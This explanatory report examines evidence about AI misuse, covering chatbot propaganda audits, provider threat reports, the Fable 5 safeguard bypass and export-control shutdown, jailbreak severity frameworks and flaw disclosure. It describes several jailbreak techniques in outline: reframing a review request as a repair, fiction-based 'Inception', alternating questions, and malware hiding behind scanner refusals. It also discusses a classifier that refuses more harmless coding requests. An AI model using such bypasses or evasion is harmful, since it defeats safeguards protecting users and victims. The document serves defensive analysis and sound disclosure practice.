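A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested a related NewsGuard finding from March 2025 that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. NewsGuard suggested that the network was flooding the web with falsehoods in the hope that AI models would absorb them. Working from Manchester and Bern, the academics put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeated them in several sessions, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim. About 8% cited a Pravda site, usually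 while casting doubt on the claim.

Nearly all these citations followed narrow questions about subjects that reputable outlets had not covered. The academics call such gaps "data voids" and think these gaps explain the results better than deliberate manipulation of the models does. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts or its rules for coding answers, and for counting claims even when a chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. Their own sample is small, since the 416 answers come from only 13 questions asked on one day.

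Ridl, which covers Russian politics, argues that the two sets of findings don't conflict, because propaganda works best where nobody else has written anything. That correctly explains how the false answers arise, but not the gap between 33% and 5%, which probably comes from how each team chose its questions and counted the answers. Typical users rarely ask about an obscure claim in a Pravda story, so the lower rate is probably the better guide to everyday use.

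NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) comes closest to measuring uplift. In July 2026, the American broadcaster and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran, and compared the answers with the first page of results from four search engines. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. They left a falsehood completely unchallenged less often than the search engines did, even though the search engines had an easy test, passing if the first page had at least one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than ordinary links.

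A propagandist may reach fewer people through a chatbot than he already does through search. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures contained useful context. The first objection is a good reason not to treat the failure rate as the rate in everyday use, but it weakens the comparison with search less, because the search engines were tested on the same questions.

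Publishing a correction doesn't always stop models from repeating a false claim. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it wrote about the false claims. None of these studies measured whether anybody believed the answers.

### What providers see in their own records

An AI company can see what malicious users type into its products, whereas testers have to imagine it. Google published reports on such misuse in February, May, September and November 2026. They also draw on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, so they cover some attacks that used other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of misuse too, including Anthropic's 2025 report on GTG-1002, an espionage campaign whose operators posed as security testers.

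| Question | What testing can show | What a provider's records can show |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output work? | Yes, if an expert checks it | Sometimes, if investigators also reach the victim |
| Who wants it? | Very little | Accounts and habits that match known groups |
| How common is it? | A success rate under chosen conditions | Detected cases on that provider's service |
| What might attackers try next? | Methods that nobody has used yet | Early experiments that someone has noticed |
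| What happens on a downloaded model? | Anything a tester can reproduce | Usually nothing |

The gap in the last row is large. According to Ynet's account of Google's September report, one Chinese espionage group installs freely available models on its victims' cloud servers, which saves it money and avoids the monitoring on commercial services. Providers can also miss part of an operation on their own products. Another group in the September report could send its work to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's coding tool Codex, so each company might have seen only part of it.

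The records support Simonovich's main conclusion. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes services that give attackers anonymous access to premium models, along with automated systems that keep opening new trial accounts. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes Google as calling the cost of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers for criminals. This makes closing accounts more worthwhile, even though sellers open new ones.

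Testers' predictions about hacking have also largely come true, although later than some headlines implied. In January 2025 Google found that government-backed hackers used Gemini mostly to work faster. By November, Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, was reporting experiments with malware that used AI during live operations. In May 2026 Google described the first zero-day exploit it had found that it believed attackers had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about.

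Google had "high confidence" in that judgement, though it did not believe the attackers had used Gemini. It cited the code's many explanatory comments, tidy textbook style and invented severity score. These are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model discovered the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google attributed the discovery to a model partly because the flaw was a mistake in the program's logic, a type that language models are good at noticing and older scanning tools tend to miss. The exploit required a valid password, and Google thinks it may have stopped the attackers before they used the exploit.

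Assessments of autonomous attacks can quickly go out of date. In the September report, one criminal used an AI coding tool and a set of agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. Google still said it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous process from start to finish. By mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google was describing a system that analysed and exploited vulnerabilities without human involvement, in connection with activity against French websites. An assessment from September would have needed correcting within ten weeks, so analysts should date their judgements and say when they will review them.

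Much of the observed misuse is more routine than the misuse simulated in tests. In its May report, Google says that attackers most often use models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting. Its chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said in November that attackers were still mostly exploiting known, unpatched flaws, but faster and on a larger scale. An organization that installs updates promptly therefore protects itself against many AI-assisted attacks, even if it knows nothing about AI.

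Influence operations fit the alarming predictions least well. Google found propagandists from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia using models to research, write and translate, but as of May it had seen no breakthrough in what their campaigns could do. This doesn't contradict NewsGuard's audits, which mostly examine whether models repeat planted falsehoods to ordinary readers who ask honest questions. Nothing in the logs of those exchanges looks like misuse, so only a test is likely to reveal the problem. The same is true of DeepSeek's insecure code, because the person asking for code has done nothing wrong.

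Attackers have also exploited models' refusals in ways that a typical jailbreak test would miss. Ynet describes how a criminal group put text about forbidden weapons into its malicious code. Security scanners built on language models refused to process the file, so the code escaped inspection. A tester who counted every refusal as a success for the safeguard would not have flagged the problem.

### Companies that sell the remedy

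Most of this evidence comes from companies that make money when people worry about the problem. Seven of the eight recommendations at the end of Cato's report on WormGPT mention Cato or its products. CrowdStrike invites readers to try its security platform, and NewsGuard sells data on false claims, which a developer with a poor score might want to buy. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced the November findings together with a Google defence product that uses Gemini.

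The findings can still be true. Security companies have access to criminals and victims that academics usually lack, and a company that invented results would risk its reputation. The more likely effects are on which results a company publishes and how it describes them. CrowdStrike, for example, would probably not have published a blog post about a study that found no difference between code for Tibet and code for Texas.

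"Up to" in a headline usually introduces the largest result, so a reader can allow for this by finding the baseline and working out the difference, as with the 19% and 27.2% in the DeepSeek study. The reader can also check whether an outsider could repeat the test. CrowdStrike published its full list of background lines and enough of its method for someone to try, and R1 is free to download. Outsiders can't repeat Google's analysis of private account records, so its reports depend more on trust.

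She should give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. CrowdStrike played down the idea of deliberate sabotage, though sabotage would have made a better story. Google acknowledged that propagandists had achieved no breakthrough. Hultquist's remark about known flaws makes the threat sound less exotic than his company's marketing does. NewsGuard took part in an experiment that made chatbots look better than search engines.

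AI developers have the opposite bias, since they want their products to look safe. A provider's threat report can serve both interests by showing that criminals are dangerous and that the provider catches them. Google may well be right that attackers probably didn't use Gemini, but confirmation from another company would be more convincing. Conclusions are most reliable when companies with different interests reach them from different evidence. The finding that access to commercial models is being resold nearly meets that standard, because Simonovich reached it by questioning the bots and Google reached it by tracking attackers.

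### A headline and an assessment

Suppose a security company hears about the garden-shop test and issues a press release under this headline:

> Hackers can turn shop chatbots into fake-review factories

The researcher, working with the shop, could write up the same invented finding like this:

> A hostile customer is unlikely (less than a one-in-five chance) to use the shop's chatbot to write fake reviews in the next three months. Confidence in this judgement is moderate. In 200 attempts through the shop's public page between 2 and 5 March, the chatbot wrote four fake reviews (about 2%) that someone could have posted unedited. All four came from one of the 20 scripts tested, and anyone who had that script would succeed far more often. The chatbot gives attackers little that they don't already have. Two of three rival chatbots wrote a similar review when simply asked, and a person can write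 one in five minutes. Competitors and businesses that sell reviews are the most likely to want them, and both have easier methods. Nobody has been seen using the chatbot this way. Staff read all 340 reviews posted since it opened and found none that resembled the test output. They would probably have noticed a large batch, but could have missed a few good ones. The main uncertainty is whether the working script succeeds at other shops that use the same model, which only the AI company can check. The risk would rise if the script appeared online or if the shop allowed the chatbot to post reviews itself. The shop should switch on the AI company's output filter and repeat the test afterwards. It doesn't need to warn customers. This assessment expires on 5 June, or as soon as either company changes the chatbot.

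## Rating how serious a finding is

Suppose the garden-shop researcher has also confirmed the address leak, using her colleague's seed order. The shop's part-time programmer can deal with only one problem this week. The leak is clearly more serious than the fake reviews, even without a formula, because a stranger could use it to find out where a customer lives. Most choices are harder. A large AI company has to compare reports about hacking, poisons and bad medical advice, and its severity ratings will affect how fast its staff respond, whom they warn, and whether they switch the product off in the meantime.

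The company can't avoid this by fixing everything. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST. He argues that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. If he is right, some prompt will always get through, but people won't necessarily find it, and the answer won't necessarily be dangerous.

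### Why the score for software bugs fits badly

Security teams have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for nearly twenty years to rate software vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The base score depends on how hard a vulnerability is to exploit and how much exploiting it could harm a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The address leak fits this scheme well, because anyone with an order number can exploit it and it reveals private data.

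This scoring system doesn't suit the fake-review jailbreak. The attacker reads no private data, changes no records and leaves the chatbot running, so the basic score would be 0. That may seem about right for fake reviews, but a jailbreak that gave a chemist a missing step for a nerve agent would also score 0, because the harm would happen outside the computer.

CVSS also doesn't measure whether an attacker could get the same thing elsewhere. This rarely matters for software flaws, since an attacker who wants one shop's customer records can't get them by breaking into another shop's database. But if one chatbot refuses to write a fake review, another may write it. CVSS also has no precise way to record that an attack works only one time in fifty.

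Even for software, CVSS is a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing vulnerabilities by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing them at random. The basic score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected system. Organisations can adjust the score for their own circumstances, but most don't. Another scheme, EPSS, provides some of the missing information by estimating the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a decision procedure called SSVC.

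### The Claude Fable 5 case

In June 2026, a dispute about how serious a finding was took one of the most capable AI models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had much stricter safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners doing defensive security work in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

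Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps others handle vulnerability reports, read their paper and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code instead. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

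Anthropic's description sounds more serious. Anthropic says the method got Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The two accounts may refer to the same script, since one way to test a repair is to check whether an attack on the program still works. The accounts aren't fully independent, because Anthropic gave Moussouris the paper privately and asked for her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

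The finding reached the government through Amazon. Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it with the White House by phone. Kahn could not establish why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it had first contacted Anthropic. CyberScoop calls Amazon's paper a threat intelligence report, but neither Anthropic nor Moussouris says that it assesses who might attack.

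On Friday 12 June, the government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States, and would have covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government let some US organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

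### Whether the finding justified the shutdown

The government cited national security. Officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem (Windows Report, *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" and return Fable 5 to general release.

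There was a reasonable case for caution. Mythos was the first model to complete both test ranges AISI uses to measure hacking ability, and only safeguards separated Fable 5 from it. Someone got past those safeguards within three days of release, so it was sensible to ask what else might get through. Kahn also points out that a model must find a vulnerability before repairing it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses in other people's code. These are good reasons for urgent testing and perhaps a short restriction, but weaker reasons for an order that also cut off defenders.

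Severity may not have been the only consideration. Kahn repeats an Axios report in which an unnamed official complained that Anthropic had consulted Moussouris, whom the administration viewed as a "radical Democrat". Axios suggested this might have contributed to the controls, but the claim rests on one anonymous source.

Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor and gave attackers nothing new. It ran the same tests on other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Kimi K2.7 is open-source, so anyone could still use it despite export controls on Fable 5.

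About 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter organised by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook. Moussouris, who signed it, acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper. They do know from their own work what other models can do, so their letter is better evidence about that than about what Amazon found.

The comparison with other models also doesn't show whether the technique could unlock greater abilities. Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, which shows that Amazon's results required no special ability. But the known vulnerabilities may have appeared in the models' training data, and the planted ones may have been easy to spot. To find out whether the technique could unlock more, someone would have to use it on code with difficult, undiscovered vulnerabilities and compare Fable 5 with its rivals. Anthropic says the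 technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it describes no such test.

Moussouris objected to calling the technique a bypass. Defenders need models to repair code, explain why the repair matters and write a test for it, which she considers the most valuable thing AI can do for them. She had also seen export controls go wrong. A 2013 international agreement restricted "intrusion software" in language so broad that it accidentally covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response, and she served on the US expert group that spent years winning exemptions.

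Fable 5 refused to review the code but did much the same work when the researchers called it a repair, so this was a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. But she was probably right that it wasn't a dangerous one. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests it believes are harmless, so someone can get past a filter without reaching anything an attacker would want. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also calls the jailbreak "minor" at most, though Techzine admits it knows little about the specifics.

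### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to block the behaviour Amazon had reported. It says the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases. If one try in a hundred got through and the tries were independent, an attacker who tried 50 times would have about a 40% chance of getting through at least once. But Anthropic says the answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

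Anthropic says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but that claim isn't in Anthropic's announcement. A statement from CAISI itself, with the number of attempts and the success rate, would be better evidence.

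The repair also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, so outsiders can't weigh the added refusals against the benefit. Resilient Cyber's author triggered a classifier while using Fable 5 to look up research on jailbreaks for his article.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so both programmers and attackers may still get help. The block is mainly useful for stopping what Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't.

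Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been right that it would weaken the model. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so whether she was wrong about the fix depends on how well the classifier handles other wordings.

### What counts as universal

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one reaches only into the safety margin, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June to be minor. That would include a separate claim by the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, if Anthropic had reviewed it.

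"A whole class" is hard to measure. FAR.AI uses a stricter test in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), where a jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one area of risk. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, co-wrote the looser definition quoted earlier, which requires only consistent success on a wide variety of requests. With a numerical threshold, two testers can agree, but the threshold separates a jailbreak that unlocks 74 requests out of 100 from one that unlocks 76, a difference an attacker would hardly notice. As with any success rate, the result also depends on the mix of requests.

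FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. Yet AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch. Both results can be right, because AISI tested earlier versions and its experts may have gone beyond public techniques. The strength of a claim that a model has no known universal jailbreak therefore depends on how thorough the search was.

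Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. Google has an interest in making this argument, but he is right that a count of universal jailbreaks does not measure how much the answers would help an attacker.

### The draft severity framework

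In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale that rates these things separately. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, so the company whose researchers had found the bypass was helping to decide how to grade such findings. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, and it has four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it measures | What gets a low score | What gets a high score |
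|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the output takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
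| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain is another name for uplift, measured here against hacking tools. It is easy to confuse with ease of weaponisation because both involve skill. A technique scores low on capability gain if the attacker must already be a good hacker to use the answers, and low on ease of weaponisation if he must be good at handling language models. An experienced hacker who is bad at prompting might get little from a technique that a skilled prompter could use at once.

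The rater adds the four scores to get a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale:

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CJS-0 | None, or informational |
| CJS-1 | Low |
| CJS-2 | Medium |
| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the finding is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the rater can raise but not lower. A rater might raise it because a narrow, unreliable jailbreak produced a critical new vulnerability in widely used software, because nobody can fix the problem soon, or because the problem becomes more dangerous in combination with another open finding.

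A finding's rating depends on when it was made. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. A model that finds it today gives the attacker no new capability, because every scanner already detects it.

### What has happened to the draft since July

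The draft has not become an agreed standard, but a very similar framework appeared in November 2026. The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework and invited comments until 21 December, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The forum advises against relying on the framework in the meantime. Anthropic co-founded the forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had contributed its draft.

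The forum's version also covers only cyber jailbreaks. It scores nearly the same four dimensions from zero to three, under the names capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two make up severity and the last two make up likelihood, which together give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and sets a floor and a ceiling for the rest.

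A capability gain of three means the jailbroken model performs about as well as it would without safeguards. Zero means it offers nothing beyond existing tools. The forum stresses that developers should handle a finding rated zero under their usage policies and the ordinary security ratings rather than ignore it.

Kumari reports in *Explained* that the forum will test this version on different jailbreaks. The most useful test would have several people rate the same jailbreaks independently.

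### Two findings and two raters

Suppose the garden-shop researcher and her colleague use the forum's scale to rate the Fable 5 bypass and a hypothetical universal jailbreak. The jailbreak is a block of text that anyone can paste into a new model, one far better at hacking than its rivals. It works in one conversation out of three. When it works, the model finds unknown vulnerabilities and writes malware, although half of the vulnerabilities it reports don't exist. A specialist found the technique after three weeks of work and $20,000 of computing, and she has told only the developer.

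| Dimension (0 to 3) | Fable 5: researcher | Fable 5: colleague | Invented: researcher | Invented: colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Capability scope | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Simple total | 6 | 6 | 9 | 8 |

For Fable 5, the researcher accepts Anthropic's comparison with weaker models and gives capability gain a zero. Her colleague thinks easy vulnerabilities can't show what the technique would do on hard ones, so he gives capability gain a one until somebody checks. They agree on scope, because the technique worked on several programs but only for one kind of task. She gives deployment a two because the request takes no skill, while he gives it a one because Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps to make their scripts. Both give discovery a three, since the technique has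 been in the news since June.

The researcher and her colleague reach the same total but different conclusions. Because she scores capability gain at zero, the finding would be left to ordinary policies under the forum's framework, while her colleague's score of one keeps it on the scale. The totals also show why capability gain needs to act as a ceiling. Without one, a harmless trick that everybody knows could score nearly as high as a dangerous secret.

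The researcher and her colleague disagree about the invented jailbreak partly because they use frameworks with different criteria. The researcher uses the forum's top score, which requires the jailbroken model to perform about as well as it would without safeguards. The model meets that requirement, since it would also report vulnerabilities that don't exist if it had no safeguards. Her colleague follows Anthropic's draft, which lowers the score if the attacker needs expert judgement to sort good answers from bad ones.

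They also differ on whether one success in three conversations is easy enough for a novice. In scoring discovery, she counts what the specialist spent, while he suspects the next person will find the technique faster. Both would have to raise their discovery scores to three if the specialist published the technique, even though the model would be no more capable. They should record a reason and a date beside each score, because an overall "high" or "critical" would hide these disagreements and changes.

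### Who should do the rating

A developer knows the most about a flaw in its own product. It can test the model without safeguards, search its logs for people using the technique, and try the same requests on other models. It also has a reason to call the flaw minor, especially when a high rating might lead a government to switch the product off. Anthropic may well have been right about Fable 5, but it chose the comparisons, ran them and announced the result. Outsiders who find a flaw may be inclined to call it serious, especially if they work for a rival.

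Resilient Cyber warns that people will doubt a scale owned by the companies it grades, just as they doubt software vendors that score their own vulnerabilities. It would prefer an industry body such as OWASP, a non-profit developing its own system for scoring AI vulnerabilities. Its author acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project. Representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are also founding members, so moving the work there would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it. Techzine is also wary of Anthropic writing rules for the whole industry. Anthropic says that governments should turn such rules into regulation and apply them equally to all developers.

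The finder and the company could score each finding separately and then exchange their reasons. They would often discover that they had assumed different things about the attacker, as the researcher and her colleague did. If they still disagreed about a serious case, a government institute or another independent tester could repeat the decisive comparison and publish its own result. The company might need to restrict the affected feature while it waited for that result.

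The scale can matter as much as the rater. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. It gives up to four points for how many vendors and models the technique affects, and the rest for how well the technique adapts to other subjects and how dangerous the output is. Anthropic's draft treats wide availability of the same capability as a reason to lower the score. 0DIN's approach makes sense for measuring how large a problem the industry has, and Anthropic's for deciding whether to withdraw one product.

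If every company used Anthropic's approach, each could rate its own jailbreak near zero because a rival's weaker safeguards already let the attacker do the same thing. Each rating might be correct under that approach, but no company would have a strong reason to fix the shared problem. The forum's instruction not to ignore a rating of zero helps a little, but it leaves the decision to each company's policies.

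### Harm the framework leaves out

The score also doesn't cover what a particular product can do. A jailbreak that gets the garden shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions is a nuisance if the chatbot only answers questions, but could be expensive if it can issue refunds. An AI company can rate the technique, but only the shop knows whether its chatbot can issue refunds. Resilient Cyber argues that the framework needs to account for the systems and data a model can reach, and what it can do without approval. Kumari reports a similar view from Microsoft, which would judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access, rather than by the technique alone.

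Neither framework covers dangerous subjects outside hacking, and Anthropic's draft also excludes fraud and scams from the scope of its cyber classifiers. Raters could adapt the four dimensions to biological weapons fairly easily by using textbooks and laboratory skills as the comparison instead of hacking tools. But a biological attack may need several difficult steps, and the developer might not get a chance to respond to early victims, so the same total score could justify a much more cautious response.

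The dimensions work worst when there is no attacker. Suppose a companion chatbot encourages a lonely teenager to stop eating. He hasn't gained a capability, turned anything into a weapon or looked for a technique, so capability gain would be zero and the rating would stop there. A developer that ranked all its reports by jailbreak severity could put this one near the bottom. For a flaw like this, a rater should ask how badly it could hurt someone, how many people in the teenager's position use the product, and whether they or anyone around them would notice in time to get help.

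## Reporting a flaw to the companies concerned

The garden-shop researcher found that the chatbot gives a customer's address to anyone who types in the order number, and that one of her scripts gets it to write fake reviews. The shop can probably fix the address leak by itself. The fake reviews may also concern the AI company and some of its rivals, so she will need to send different reports to different people.

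### Where the fault lies

The comparisons she ran during the test will often show whom to tell. The AI company needs to know if the review script also works without the shop's instructions. If the script works only on the shop's page, she can report it to the shop. The shop also needs to know about the address leak, because it comes from the order tool, which belongs to the shop whichever model is connected to it. The hosting company needs a report if she reaches something that neither the shop nor the AI company put there, such as another business's files on the same server.

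The tester doesn't have to be certain which company is responsible before she writes. A company can redirect a report that gives her best guess and the reason for it, but customers' addresses stay exposed while she runs more tests. Some faults are also the responsibility of two companies. The AI company can train its model to refuse the script, which may take weeks, and the shop can switch on the filter today. She should write to both and tell each about the other, so that neither assumes the other is already fixing the problem.

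### Finding the channel

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for reporting channels at 264 AI companies, using a method that any tester can copy. They searched for a security.txt file, a standard text file that lists a website's security contact. They also checked the bug bounty platforms HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Huntr, ran ordinary web searches and read the companies' own sites. They found no channel at 96 of the companies, two of which may have closed down.

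Their sample left out businesses that merely put a chatbot on their website, and a garden shop is unlikely to have a security.txt file. The researcher should write to the owner or whoever runs the website. In her first message, she can say that strangers can see customers' addresses, then ask where to send the details. She shouldn't explain the method in that message, because she doesn't know who reads the shop's general inbox.

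The difficulty in reporting a flaw to a large AI developer is choosing between channels. *FLARE-AI*, a study by Longpre and colleagues, found that developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and that more than one of OpenAI's channels may cover the same flaw. Google's reward programme for AI vulnerabilities defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three, and it sends reports of prohibited content elsewhere. Many of the AI researchers Longpre's team spoke to didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and the team thinks this confusion contributes to a habit of posting jailbreaks on social media.

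If a flaw lets an attacker reach data, accounts or computers that he shouldn't, the researcher should usually report it through the company's security channel. If the model only writes something it should have refused, the safety channel is probably the better choice. She should read the terms before submitting anything, because some bounty programmes require secrecy, which could prevent her from warning a shop that uses the model.

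### A report that someone can act on

The person who opens the report will first try to repeat the test. Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting systems ask only for the model's name, or leave everything else to a free-text box, so the researcher has to supply the rest without being asked. Her two reports might contain the following:

| What to state | Address leak, sent to the shop | Fake reviews, sent to the AI company |
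|---|---|---|
| Problem | The chatbot gives out a customer's address in reply to an order number | One script gets the chatbot to write a review that someone could post |
| Version and access route | Shop's public page, not logged in | Shop's public page; it shows no model version |
| Date and place | 9 March, from Britain | 2 to 5 March, from Britain |
| Settings | Order lookup on | Shop's own instructions; output filter apparently off |
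| Success rate | 5 of 5 tries | 4 of 10 tries with this script; none of 190 with the others |
| Evidence | One screenshot with the address blacked out | The script and one review, sent by a secure route |
| Rule broken | Shop's privacy notice | AI company's ban on fake reviews |
| Possible repair | Check who is logged in before giving an address | Train the model to refuse; advise the shop to use the filter |
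| Who else knows | Her colleague, whose order she used | Her colleague and the shop |

The success rate matters because it determines how many times the company has to try the script to reproduce the flaw. If the script works 40% of the time, an engineer who sends it once will probably see a refusal. If he sends it five times, the chance that every try fails is about 8% (0.6^5). If the researcher had reported only her overall rate of 2%, without saying which script worked, an engineer who picked ten tries at random from her whole set would see no success about 82% of the time, and might close the report because he couldn't reproduce the problem.

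A tester should send just enough evidence for somebody to repeat the test. If a model writes fake reviews, one example is enough, and if the subject is dangerous, the opening lines of the answer may be enough. She should never attach material that is illegal to possess. It also helps to separate what she saw from what she suspects. If "the output filter is apparently off" is labelled as a guess, an engineer who finds the filter on can see that the rest of the report still stands.

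### Waiting for a reply

In her report, she should state when she would like an answer and what it should cover. For the fake reviews, she might ask the AI company to tell her within two weeks whether it can reproduce the problem and who is handling it. For the address leak, two days is reasonable. These deadlines are separate from any publication date, which she and the companies can agree on later.

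In their review of earlier research, Piao and colleagues list slow replies, arguments over severity and little feedback as common complaints among people who report software bugs. When a reply is slow, a reminder through a different channel sometimes helps, because the first message may have gone to the wrong team. When a company announces a repair, the researcher should repeat the original test with the same number of tries. A single refusal would be weak evidence that the repair worked if the script had failed six times out of ten beforehand.

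If the second message also goes unanswered, or if several companies have the same flaw, she can take the report to a coordinator, an organisation that works out which companies the report concerns, contacts them and usually publishes a notice. The coordinator has contacts she lacks and may be harder for a company to ignore, but it can't force anyone to reply.

### Two kinds of flaw

How well reporting works depends heavily on the flaw. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting that limits the chatbot's contact with outside systems, so that prompt injections have fewer ways to send a user's data to an attacker. A November 2026 report described a way around it, which OpenAI has patched. OpenAI alone is responsible for the setting, and its purpose is narrow. Someone who finds a flaw can demonstrate it with invented data, and OpenAI can run the same test before and after the patch. Other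 routes may remain, but they can agree on whether this one is closed.

No single company is responsible for a jailbreak that works on many companies' products. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (VU#667211, 2025) is a public notice about two of them. The CERT Coordination Center, a coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University, published it with sponsorship from the US agency CISA. David Kuszmar reported the first jailbreak, which he called "Inception" and which relied on fiction. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which alternated between harmless and harmful questions. The center treated the problem as an industry-wide weakness because almost identical wording worked on every affected product.

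The first jailbreak affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot. The second affected all of these except Meta AI. The center rated each jailbreak low in severity on its own but warned that misuse was more likely because so many services were affected. It also pointed out that attackers could hide their activity behind a legitimate service.

| Company | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication on 25 April | Response in the notice |
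|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Statement dated 27 March |
| Anthropic | 6 March | 50 | No statement received |
| Google | 6 March | 50 | No statement received |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | No statement received |
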